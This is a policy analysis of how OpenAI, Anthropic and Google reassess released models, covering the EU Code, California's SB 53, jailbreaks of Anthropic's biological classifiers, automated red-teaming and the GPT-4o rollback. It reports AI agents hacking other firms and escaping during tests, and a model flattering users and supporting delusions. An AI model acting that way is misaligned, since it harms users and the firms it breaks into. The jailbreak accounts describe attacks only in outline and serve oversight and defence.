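OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28, 2026, serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI commits to updating its report on a model after a serious incident that materially undermines the case for accepting the risk, even if the model has not changed. On this point it is firmer than the Preparedness Framework, which has only a review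 of safeguards and an emergency fast track for such a case.

The commitment covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI sets no deadline for completing an update. The Code requires quicker tests between full assessments, but OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" conduct them. The section on model reports also gives no measure for deciding when a model is "substantially modified" under California's law.

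OpenAI will assess the compliance framework itself at least every 12 months. Its legal department will consider factors such as new laws, new capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry, and will oversee any changes. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with its reasons within 30 days of a material update, which matches California's deadline.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. The document covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sets out capability tiers, protections for model weights and the company's response to incidents. By July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a page about its voluntary commitments, also listed harmful manipulation among these risks. OpenAI's document for the EU Code covers this risk too, so Anthropic probably added it with Europe in mind.

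The announcement doesn't describe any circumstances in which Anthropic would reassess a released model. In it, Anthropic also argues for a federal law that would require developers to update a system card only "if models are substantially modified". Anthropic's firmest public commitment to reassess unchanged models is still the Risk Report schedule in its voluntary policy. Its legal duty to respond to new evidence therefore comes mainly from the Code.

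SB 53 does not make a voluntary policy enforceable when a company keeps it separate from the document the law requires, so the company can still drop a major promise from it. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it openly removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary.

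The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by ignoring a line in the Preparedness Framework. Since May, OpenAI has designated a different document as its framework under that law, although it also writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". If the same dispute arose now, the Midas Project would probably first have to show that the Preparedness Framework is still legally binding.

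There is a reasonable case for the separation. A company that can be fined for breaking any of its promises will make fewer of them, and a voluntary policy lets it try something more ambitious than the law requires. How far readers can rely on a promise depends on which document it is in.

### Who can contest a company's judgment

The law has barely changed who decides on updates inside the companies. OpenAI has given the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes, but it doesn't name a person or body to judge whether there are reasonable grounds for an update.

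The AI Office is the outside body best placed to disagree with a company, because it receives the Model Report without the redactions made for the public. The report includes the conditions under which the company said its justification would fail, so the office can compare them with what has happened since. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls since August 2, 2026. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

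Outsiders can give the AI Office evidence but can't force a reassessment. Under the AI Act, companies that build products on a model can lodge complaints, and a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert. The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer. A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These provisions could matter a lot in practice, since outsiders are more likely than the company to look for evidence that its determination was wrong.

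A signatory has to publish a summary of its Model Report, or of an update, only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore fully reassess a model and report the result only to the AI Office.

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for a violation. Members of the public can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. A watchdog group that thinks a company has ignored a trigger can only try to persuade the Attorney General to act. It may not learn whether there is an investigation, as the Midas Project found.

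### The first inquiry

The Commission began using its new powers within about ten weeks. The AI Office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the inquiry on October 14. By December 6 the Commission was "currently assessing" the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The agents had broken into Hugging Face and three other firms.

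The companies may have a good legal defense. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, and some argue that its research exemption covers the agents' escapes because they happened during tests. The Code supports the opposite view, because signatories promise to manage risks and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act and can't extend the Act to exempt activities.

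Even if the exemption protects the tests, the Commission could ask about models already on sale in Europe. The Code lists a serious incident with a similar model as an example of grounds for updating a Model Report. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to show either that they had reassessed their released models or that the incidents gave them no reasonable grounds to do so.

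## Two hypothetical findings put through the three frameworks

The three companies have run into different problems with different models, so it's hard to compare their rules by looking at what each company did. This section instead applies all three frameworks to the same two findings, both of which are invented.

In the first case, an outside tester finds a universal jailbreak of a model's biological safeguards five weeks after release and reports it privately to the company. The company had decided before release that the model needed these safeguards and that they worked well enough.

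In the second case, a company concludes that its model has not reached a biological-weapons threshold because the model scored below a set level in testing. Three months after release, the company's staff find a better way to draw out the model's abilities, and it scores above that level. The model, its features and its users haven't changed.

The higher score removes OpenAI's reason for ruling the threshold out, but it doesn't prove that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI notes in its Frontier Governance Framework that some tests can help rule out a threshold, but that a model can pass them without having reached it.

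The table applies the voluntary frameworks in force in early December 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreak:** which clause applies | The promise to maintain ASL-3 protections, and the next Risk Report | The review of safeguards that are "not working as expected" | The clause on updates after release |
| "Will" or "may" | "Will" | "Will" | "May" |
| What the finding must amount to | Protections weaker than the original ones; no test for the report | "Reasonable evidence" | Not stated, but only "material" changes to a safety case need review |
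| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| By when | The next Risk Report | No deadline | No deadline |
| What the public would learn | How well Anthropic thinks the safeguards work | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing guaranteed |
| **Higher score:** which clause applies | The next Risk Report | None clearly; possibly the fast track | Possibly the response to an alert threshold |
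| "Will" or "may" | "Will" | "Can" | "Will", if the clause applies |
| What the finding must amount to | No test | A change in understanding that "requires urgent response" | A model reaching an alert threshold |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Nobody named |
| By when | The next Risk Report | No deadline | No deadline |
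| What the public would learn | The evidence, and whether Anthropic thinks the model has crossed the threshold | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing guaranteed |

### The jailbreak

OpenAI's clause fits the jailbreak best, and it uses the word "will". Its weak point, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, is the phrase "as expected". Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it chooses a way to measure each safeguard and sets an "efficacy threshold" for it, so its staff should be able to tell whether the jailbreak has pushed a safeguard below standard. But OpenAI didn't tie the review clause to that threshold, and it doesn't promise to publish the figure. AI Lab Watch made a similar complaint about the whole framework, saying it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI specifies so little about the level of assurance.

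Anthropic promises that its filters for dangerous exchanges will be at least as robust as an early version, its initial Constitutional Classifiers. Someone with access to both versions could test this. A single jailbreak would breach that promise only if it showed that the new filters were weaker than the old ones. Anthropic also says in a footnote that this part of the policy is an overview of commitments made elsewhere. Its clearest duty is therefore to use its next Risk Report to discuss how effective the safeguards are.

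Under Google's framework, the tester's report may not count. The clause on updates refers to "post-market monitoring", and another section lists external evaluations separately from such monitoring. On a generous reading the report would count, but the clause would still only permit Google to update its assessment. Google says its process will enable it to "detect substantial changes that invalidate our risk assessment", but it doesn't say what it must do after detecting one.

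All three companies would probably patch the jailbreak quickly, whatever their frameworks require. It is much less certain that they would reassess their earlier judgment that the safeguards were good enough.

### The higher score

Google's framework may have the strongest wording for the higher score, even though it requires so little after a jailbreak. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google "will assess the proximity of the model to the CCL" and analyze the risk. This commitment isn't limited to models awaiting release, so it arguably applies if Google cleared the model because it stayed below the alert threshold and better testing now puts it above.

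A less favorable reading is based on Google's glossary, which describes response plans as a way to prepare for "future models" reaching a critical level. On that reading, Google could use the new score to prepare for its next model and leave the old determination unchanged. It could also raise the alert threshold if it still thought the model was far from the critical level. Nothing in the framework would have required Google's staff to retest the old model in the first place.

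OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. If a model scores below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks High or Critical capability. The new score removes the basis for that conclusion, but the framework requires a Capabilities Report only for a new or updated deployment, and this deployment is neither. OpenAI could use its fast track if it considered the matter urgent. Its separate compliance document covers a case like this for models under the EU's AI Act, but OpenAI promises only to update its report "as appropriate".

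Anthropic would have to address the score eventually, because each Risk Report covers the capabilities of every public model. If the higher score had been in hacking, Anthropic would have had no threshold to reconsider, because its policy has none for cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google both have one.

### Adjectives, deciders and deadlines

Suppose the jailbreak took an expert two weeks to build and the company patched it in a day. One official could call it "reasonable evidence" that the safeguards had failed, while another could say the company had always expected a few jailbreaks and the quick patch showed the system working. The clause allows both readings, so the result depends on who is reading it.

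So it matters who reads the evidence. At Anthropic, the tester could write to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a board member could later ask what the officer did about it. OpenAI names an advisory group and a final decision-maker. Google may have an equally capable official, but an outsider can't know who that is or whether the evidence reached them.

The lack of deadlines may do the most damage, because outsiders can't tell an unfinished review from one that never began. If the tester heard nothing for four months, OpenAI and Google could both truthfully say that they had broken no time limit. Anthropic would at least have a Risk Report due, although a jailbreak that came after the coverage date might not be included until the following report.

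### How much discretion companies need

The companies have good reasons for wanting some discretion. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. Its most accurate tests were also changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It dropped a rule setting elicitation at 1% of compute because it had found that new research can make specific methods outdated. If a company had written a particular test and score into its framework in 2023, every new model would probably trigger the clause by now, and it would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones.

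Fixed deadlines can also lead to hasty work, as Anthropic found with its three-month testing interval. The people who best understand a jailbreak often have to fix it too, and a report due the same week would take them away from the fix.

Discretion doesn't always lead to delay or silence. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model, though no clause in the Preparedness Framework set a deadline for that announcement. But the model wasn't yet on sale, which made it easier to be open.

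Commercial interest is the main reason to distrust discretion. A model is probably most valuable in the months just after its release, which is when both of these findings arrive. Google says that its assessments will often be partly subjective and that it weighs protections in proportion to risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it means the people judging the evidence are also supposed to consider what the company would lose by acting on it. When two readings of "material" are both defensible, most people, even honest ones, will find it easier to accept the one that leaves a successful product alone.

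Outsiders also can't show that OpenAI broke its clause unless they know what OpenAI expected of its safeguards. Google's clause uses the word "may", so Google can't break it.

Greater access for outsiders would only partly solve this. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without judging whether the report gave the jailbreak enough weight. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI are meant to evaluate its safeguards and monitoring, among other things, and their protocols cover dispute resolution and publication. They may see far more evidence than other critics, but they would still need a definite rule to compare it with.

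There are strong reasons to give the companies discretion over which tests to use and how to interpret the results, but much weaker reasons to leave open whether anyone must review the evidence, who must do it, and when they must respond. Even if tests go out of date every few months, Google can still name an official to review the evidence.

### A clause that outsiders could check

OpenAI already has roughly the right kind of rule for its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages staff if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Experts still judge whether the alarm is real, but if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes of the alert that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

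Thirty minutes would be absurdly short for reassessing a model's biological capabilities, but the same structure could work over weeks. OpenAI's clause on safeguards might be rewritten like this, with a second condition to cover the higher score:

> Anyone may report to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group that a released model's safeguard performs below its efficacy threshold, or that a released model scores above an indicative threshold OpenAI used to rule out a capability level. The chair will log the report within two business days and may dismiss it only if staff cannot reproduce the result. Within 30 days of the report, the chief executive, advised by the group, will decide whether the earlier determination still stands, using whatever tests and evidence they consider best, and will record the reasons. If the chief executive has not decided by then, OpenAI will block the affected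 uses of the model until they do. Within 45 days of the report, OpenAI will publish the date it arrived, the determination concerned and the result, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

This wording is only an illustration, and having deadlines matters more than their exact length. It leaves the experts free to choose their tests and reach their own conclusion. In the jailbreak case, they could still decide that the safeguards were sufficient because OpenAI would catch the attacker in other ways. But the tester would know when the report was submitted, and could tell on day 46 whether OpenAI had published a result.

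An outsider wouldn't know when OpenAI's own staff had found a higher score. In that case, the outside assessors would need access to the chair's log to compare its entries with what OpenAI had published.

Blocking the affected uses after 30 days treats released models with the same caution OpenAI showed before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, when it couldn't rule out High capability. A company might still rush to clear a model just before the deadline, but it would have to record its reasons, and the assessors could read them.

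Under the clause, OpenAI would still set the efficacy and indicative thresholds, and could set them so that hardly any report qualified. Publishing the thresholds would discourage this, though some figures might help attackers. A popular model might also attract dozens of reports about similar jailbreaks, so OpenAI would need to be able to group them.

The harder problem is that the clause would give OpenAI a reason not to retest its old models, since a higher score would start the deadline. Outsiders could find some of these higher scores, but they usually lack access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The clause would therefore work better if OpenAI also had to retest every released model on a schedule, using its latest elicitation methods. Anthropic already produces Risk Reports on a schedule, but its policy doesn't require it to repeat old tests with new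 methods for each report.

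## Jailbreaks found after release: Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards

The jailbreak case has come up in practice. Since Anthropic first released a model with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, testers have repeatedly got past the company's biological-weapons filters. Anthropic predicted at the start how often dangerous jailbreaks would be available, and it has since published enough to check that prediction, at least roughly.

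### The decision on Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it judged that its safeguards were good enough for a model that could significantly help a novice build a biological weapon, but it hadn't decided whether Opus 4 was such a model. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company would keep testing and might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below that capability threshold.

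Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 precautionary because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic also wanted practice with the protections before it was certain to need them.

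Anthropic set out its case for the safeguards in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The main protection was a set of real-time classifiers. Anthropic backed these up with a bug bounty, searches of criminal forums, and "offline monitoring", in which slower and more accurate classifiers check conversations afterward.

The ASL-3 standard required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to a weapon, and rejected the view that its safeguards had to work every time. Because it expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, it worried most about universal jailbreaks that were also "highly effective", meaning that the answers stayed nearly as detailed and accurate as an unguarded model's.

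The best evidence that these jailbreaks were hard to find came from a public challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed might be weaker, because they were smaller and it had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests.

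From all this it predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would "generally be available for 1 day out of 5–10, or less".

### What would refute the prediction

A prediction in this form depends on the share of days on which a public jailbreak is available, so a single jailbreak doesn't refute it. That share is roughly the number of jailbreaks that appear in a year, multiplied by the days each stays usable and divided by 365. Anthropic thought it could often fix a jailbreak in 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers, but that a more fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix.

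| Days each jailbreak stays usable | Jailbreaks a year that reach 1 day in 10 | Jailbreaks a year that reach 1 day in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The prediction can fail even when jailbreaks are rare if fixes are slow. If Anthropic takes ten days to fix each one, three public jailbreaks a year still leave it within the stricter limit. If each fix takes sixty days, two jailbreaks a year put it over both limits.

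Another weakness of the prediction is that it treats continuous and scattered availability alike. A single jailbreak that stayed public for sixty days in a row would be available for 16% of the year, which is within the looser limit, but it would give an attacker two months of uninterrupted help, the kind Anthropic considers most dangerous. The same sixty days scattered through the year would be much less useful to an attacker.

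Severity is harder to judge, because Anthropic didn't say how much detail a jailbreak has to preserve to count as "highly effective", and admitted that this is often unclear. The figure also excludes private jailbreaks. Anthropic dealt with those separately, arguing that an attacker was unlikely to find one well before the bounty hunters and everyone else who was looking.

The approach would fail if short conversations were enough to get a useful plan. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might get one in a single session, and said it was less confident in its safeguards against that. thezvi considers this quite plausible, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps. If so, a jailbreak that works on one question for an afternoon could lead to serious damage, and the number of days a year that a universal jailbreak is available would be the wrong measure.

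Anthropic attached a reassessment trigger to its argument. If it learned of a meaningful change that "could materially affect the strength of the arguments", the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days". Anthropic promised to watch for changes including an increase in public jailbreaks and products that had lost their classifiers. This was more than version 2.2 of the policy required. However, Anthropic described its possible responses as examples rather than commitments, and it decided for itself which changes were meaningful.

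Governments may be less tolerant of jailbreaks than Anthropic is. In June 2026, Amazon researchers described a way to get Claude Fable 5 to write code for exploiting software flaws, and the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access to the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 worldwide for 18 days and retrained the classifier, according to F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap. Security is not*. No jailbreak of the biological-weapons safeguards is known to have led to a model's withdrawal.

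### The first nine months

In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic invited researchers to find universal jailbreaks in the new safeguards' classifiers before it deployed them. That bounty and other tests found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, so Anthropic knew about some of the flaws when it declared the safeguards adequate. It said it had effective fixes for all of these jailbreaks.

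The bounty continued after release, with more than 100 active participants a month and a top payment that rose from $26,000 to $45,000. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic wrote that US and British government testers had also discovered universal jailbreaks, one of them with an automated system, and that it was using the findings to improve its defenses.

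In early 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced what it believed was the first fully automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's classifiers. People had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking the same defense system and found only one fully successful method.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was replacing the classifiers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased compute use by 23.7%. The redesign in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) used one-fortieth as much compute as the version the researchers compared it with, and refused only 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. But each redesign makes the tests of the previous version less relevant,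 so Anthropic generally ran a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change.

Until this point, Anthropic had treated each jailbreak as something to patch. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it reconsidered whether the safeguards were adequate, quoting its May prediction and comparing it with what had happened. Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak since the launch. The firms it hired to search private forums had found none either, but it couldn't tell whether none existed or the firms couldn't get into the right places. It had fixed every privately reported jailbreak except the latest, which it was still fixing. It concluded that highly effective public jailbreaks were rare, and rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible".

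This counts as a formal reassessment. The prediction about public jailbreaks had held easily. The evidence on repairs was worse, because privately reported jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". Anthropic gave no repair times, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table above applies. Repairs that take a few weeks would be tolerable if public jailbreaks remain as rare as they have been, but if repairs take several months, the first serious public jailbreak could be enough to make the prediction false.

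Two changes also made it harder to know whether the safeguards were working. In May, Anthropic had described offline monitoring as a way to catch jailbreaks in actual use and measure how often people found them. It later gave this monitoring a lower priority because the results weren't "actionable enough". With less monitoring, Anthropic's statement that it knew of no public jailbreaks was weaker evidence that there were none. Anthropic also repeated most of its list of changes to watch for, but left out the promise that the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate them within 30 days.

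### The capability question stays open

Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still had not decided whether its models needed ASL-3. In one trial, people who drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon using Opus 4 without safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. This was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. But later Claude models had passed the ASL-3 mark on long virology tasks. Anthropic wrote that its protected models "potentially do meet" the threshold, but that the company was highly uncertain.

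Anthropic now reserves its expensive human trials for weaker models, where the result decides which protections they get. It gives ASL-3 protections to any model that automated tests show to be about as capable as Opus 4 or better. This policy is cautious and a sensible use of money, but it means that nobody knows how much harm a successful jailbreak could do, and Anthropic may never find out.

Anthropic did reach a determination on novel weapons, after changing the threshold. Until May 2026 the threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" capable groups create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in its August report that its models may significantly help the relevant groups but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may track the danger better, and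 thezvi called expert substitution a reasonable main scenario but worried about focusing on it alone. Still, a reader who saw only that the models were below the threshold could easily miss that Anthropic had changed it.

### The filters that were off

The worst failure of the safeguards lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, when the biological classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so users needed no jailbreak. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, and Constantin reports that Anthropic admitted a would-be attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

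To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors and other users had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 test transcripts, and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring, though it depends on how well the model picked out the high-risk transcripts from 133 million exchanges.

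In the May 2025 report, Anthropic said it would treat any period when its output classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions as "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" a period with a universal jailbreak available. By that standard, tens of thousands of people had the equivalent of a universal jailbreak for eleven months. Because the gap wasn't public, it doesn't count against the prediction. But Anthropic had also promised to check that its models still had working classifiers wherever it deployed them, and it overlooked these platforms.

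In August, Anthropic corrected its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". This is the clearest formal reassessment in the history of these safeguards. Anthropic also said that the discovery made similar failures more likely. The gap had closed in April, but readers of the February report did not learn until August 14 that its rating was wrong.

The report also covers a smaller breach. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. These included Claude Mythos Preview, which ran without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. According to thezvi, it also reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi remarked that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them.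 Testing the classifiers harder would not have revealed either failure.

thezvi found that the August discussion of jailbreaks mostly repeated earlier reports, but highlighted that UK AISI seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, including the bounty.

Some people have also made real attempts to misuse the models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The misuse involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Some Haiku and Sonnet models have only the basic ASL-2 protections, so these cases don't necessarily show that the stronger filters failed. Anthropic has usually resolved misuse informally, by stopping the activity, strengthening its safeguards and sharing intelligence.

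### The machine that beat the bounty hunters

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) set a goal of developing a way to test its safeguards that would outperform all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. On October 19, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological classifiers between April 20 and September 11.

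The system attacked three generations of classifiers that Anthropic had used in its products, with the same eight questions the bounty hunters had faced. It found a more severe jailbreak than the humans had in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed no more than 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026).

The filters that Anthropic had relied on to protect its products had flaws more serious than those that participants in one bounty found. The participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the technical account that Anthropic published in November. The bounty results alone would have suggested that the classifiers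 were working well.

The result weakens an argument Anthropic made in February, when it doubted that attackers would find private jailbreaks because "even fairly extensive red-teaming" had found only a few universal ones. The testers probably found so few partly because they weren't good enough at finding them. Testers in the dedicated bounties that Anthropic ran before deploying new classifiers probably missed flaws for the same reason.

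The comparison is limited because Anthropic scored each question separately, so the result doesn't show that any one method worked on all eight. A universal jailbreak would have to work on most of them. The new jailbreaks weren't public, so the May 2025 prediction still stands. An ordinary attacker would need a comparable system and would have to avoid getting caught while using it. The risk of getting caught is less reassuring now that Anthropic does less offline monitoring, and UK AISI had already shown that outsiders can build automated attacks. However, Anthropic can now find such flaws in days and fix them before anyone else finds them, which is probably the biggest improvement in its testing since 2025.

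Anthropic presented the result as a goal completed ahead of schedule. It doesn't appear to have reopened its August judgment of the safeguards, and its policy doesn't require it to do so before the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027. For now, the system will mainly improve the testing of later classifiers. The EU Code might require Anthropic to update its Model Report because of the better testing method, but the public might never learn of the update.

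Anthropic has also changed its classifiers for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. In August 2026 it retrained Fable 5's classifier to block far fewer harmless biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes checking that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research content. Overblocking hinders biologists' work, but a looser filter needs its own evidence of robustness, and the automated system is now the obvious way to get it.

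### OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, also as a precaution. It has handled jailbreaks much as Anthropic has, up to the point where Anthropic goes back to its earlier judgment. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a UK AISI researcher described finding attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, reporting them to OpenAI and working with the company to fix them. UK AISI's automated attack also succeeded against one of OpenAI's input classifiers.

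In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biological questions. Testing ran from April 28 to July 27 and covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). Anthropic's bounty pays more and has run in some form since May 2025.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published anything like Anthropic's February comparison of its prediction with the evidence. If someone won the $25,000, OpenAI might have had to review GPT-5.5's safeguards, but it could have kept the result private.

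## Events outside the thresholds: the GPT-4o rollback and the Claude Code espionage campaign

Jailbreaks of Anthropic's biological safeguards are relevant to a determination because the company's policy has a threshold for biological weapons. No threshold covered two other events of 2025. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. In September, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Both companies learned of the problem from live use, acted within days and published a long account. Neither account mentions a capability or safeguard determination.

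### The update that flattered users

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Each update included reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thinks the ratings made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

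The update generally did well in automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, a comparison with the existing version, seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they weren't specifically looking for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Staff had discussed that risk for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the other results were good, a decision it later said was "the wrong call".

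OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that it supported delusions. By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday chief executive Sam Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each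 week.

OpenAI then changed how it approves launches. Until April, the safety tests that could block a launch had focused mostly on malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. It promised to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests and promised to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected it to be minor. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called the first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

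### Why no tracked category applied

OpenAI had published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework nine days before the rollout began, removing persuasion from the risks it tracks. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing and reported that a response from OpenAI's own o3 model recommended restoring persuasion as at least a research category (an area OpenAI studies but doesn't formally track).

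The old persuasion category probably wouldn't have caught the problem either, though the timing of its removal looks bad. Its highest level covered a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The April update made GPT-4o agree with what people already believed, which is nearly the opposite. The beta framework also took account of observed misuse, but here the problem came from the model's behavior with ordinary users.

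Sycophancy would have had trouble qualifying as a new category too. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

| Criterion | How sycophancy compares |
|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal path to severe harm | Arguable, through bad advice on health or encouragement of delusions |
| Measurable: tests can track it | Probably, since OpenAI began adding tests soon afterward |
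| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful over a few days, less so over years |
| Net new: not achievable with the tools of 2021 | Arguable, since flattery is old but personal flattery on this scale is not |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: felt at once, or impossible to put right | Mostly no, since OpenAI could withdraw the update |

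There is also a more basic mismatch. A capability determination concerns what a model can do, whereas sycophancy concerns what it tends to do.

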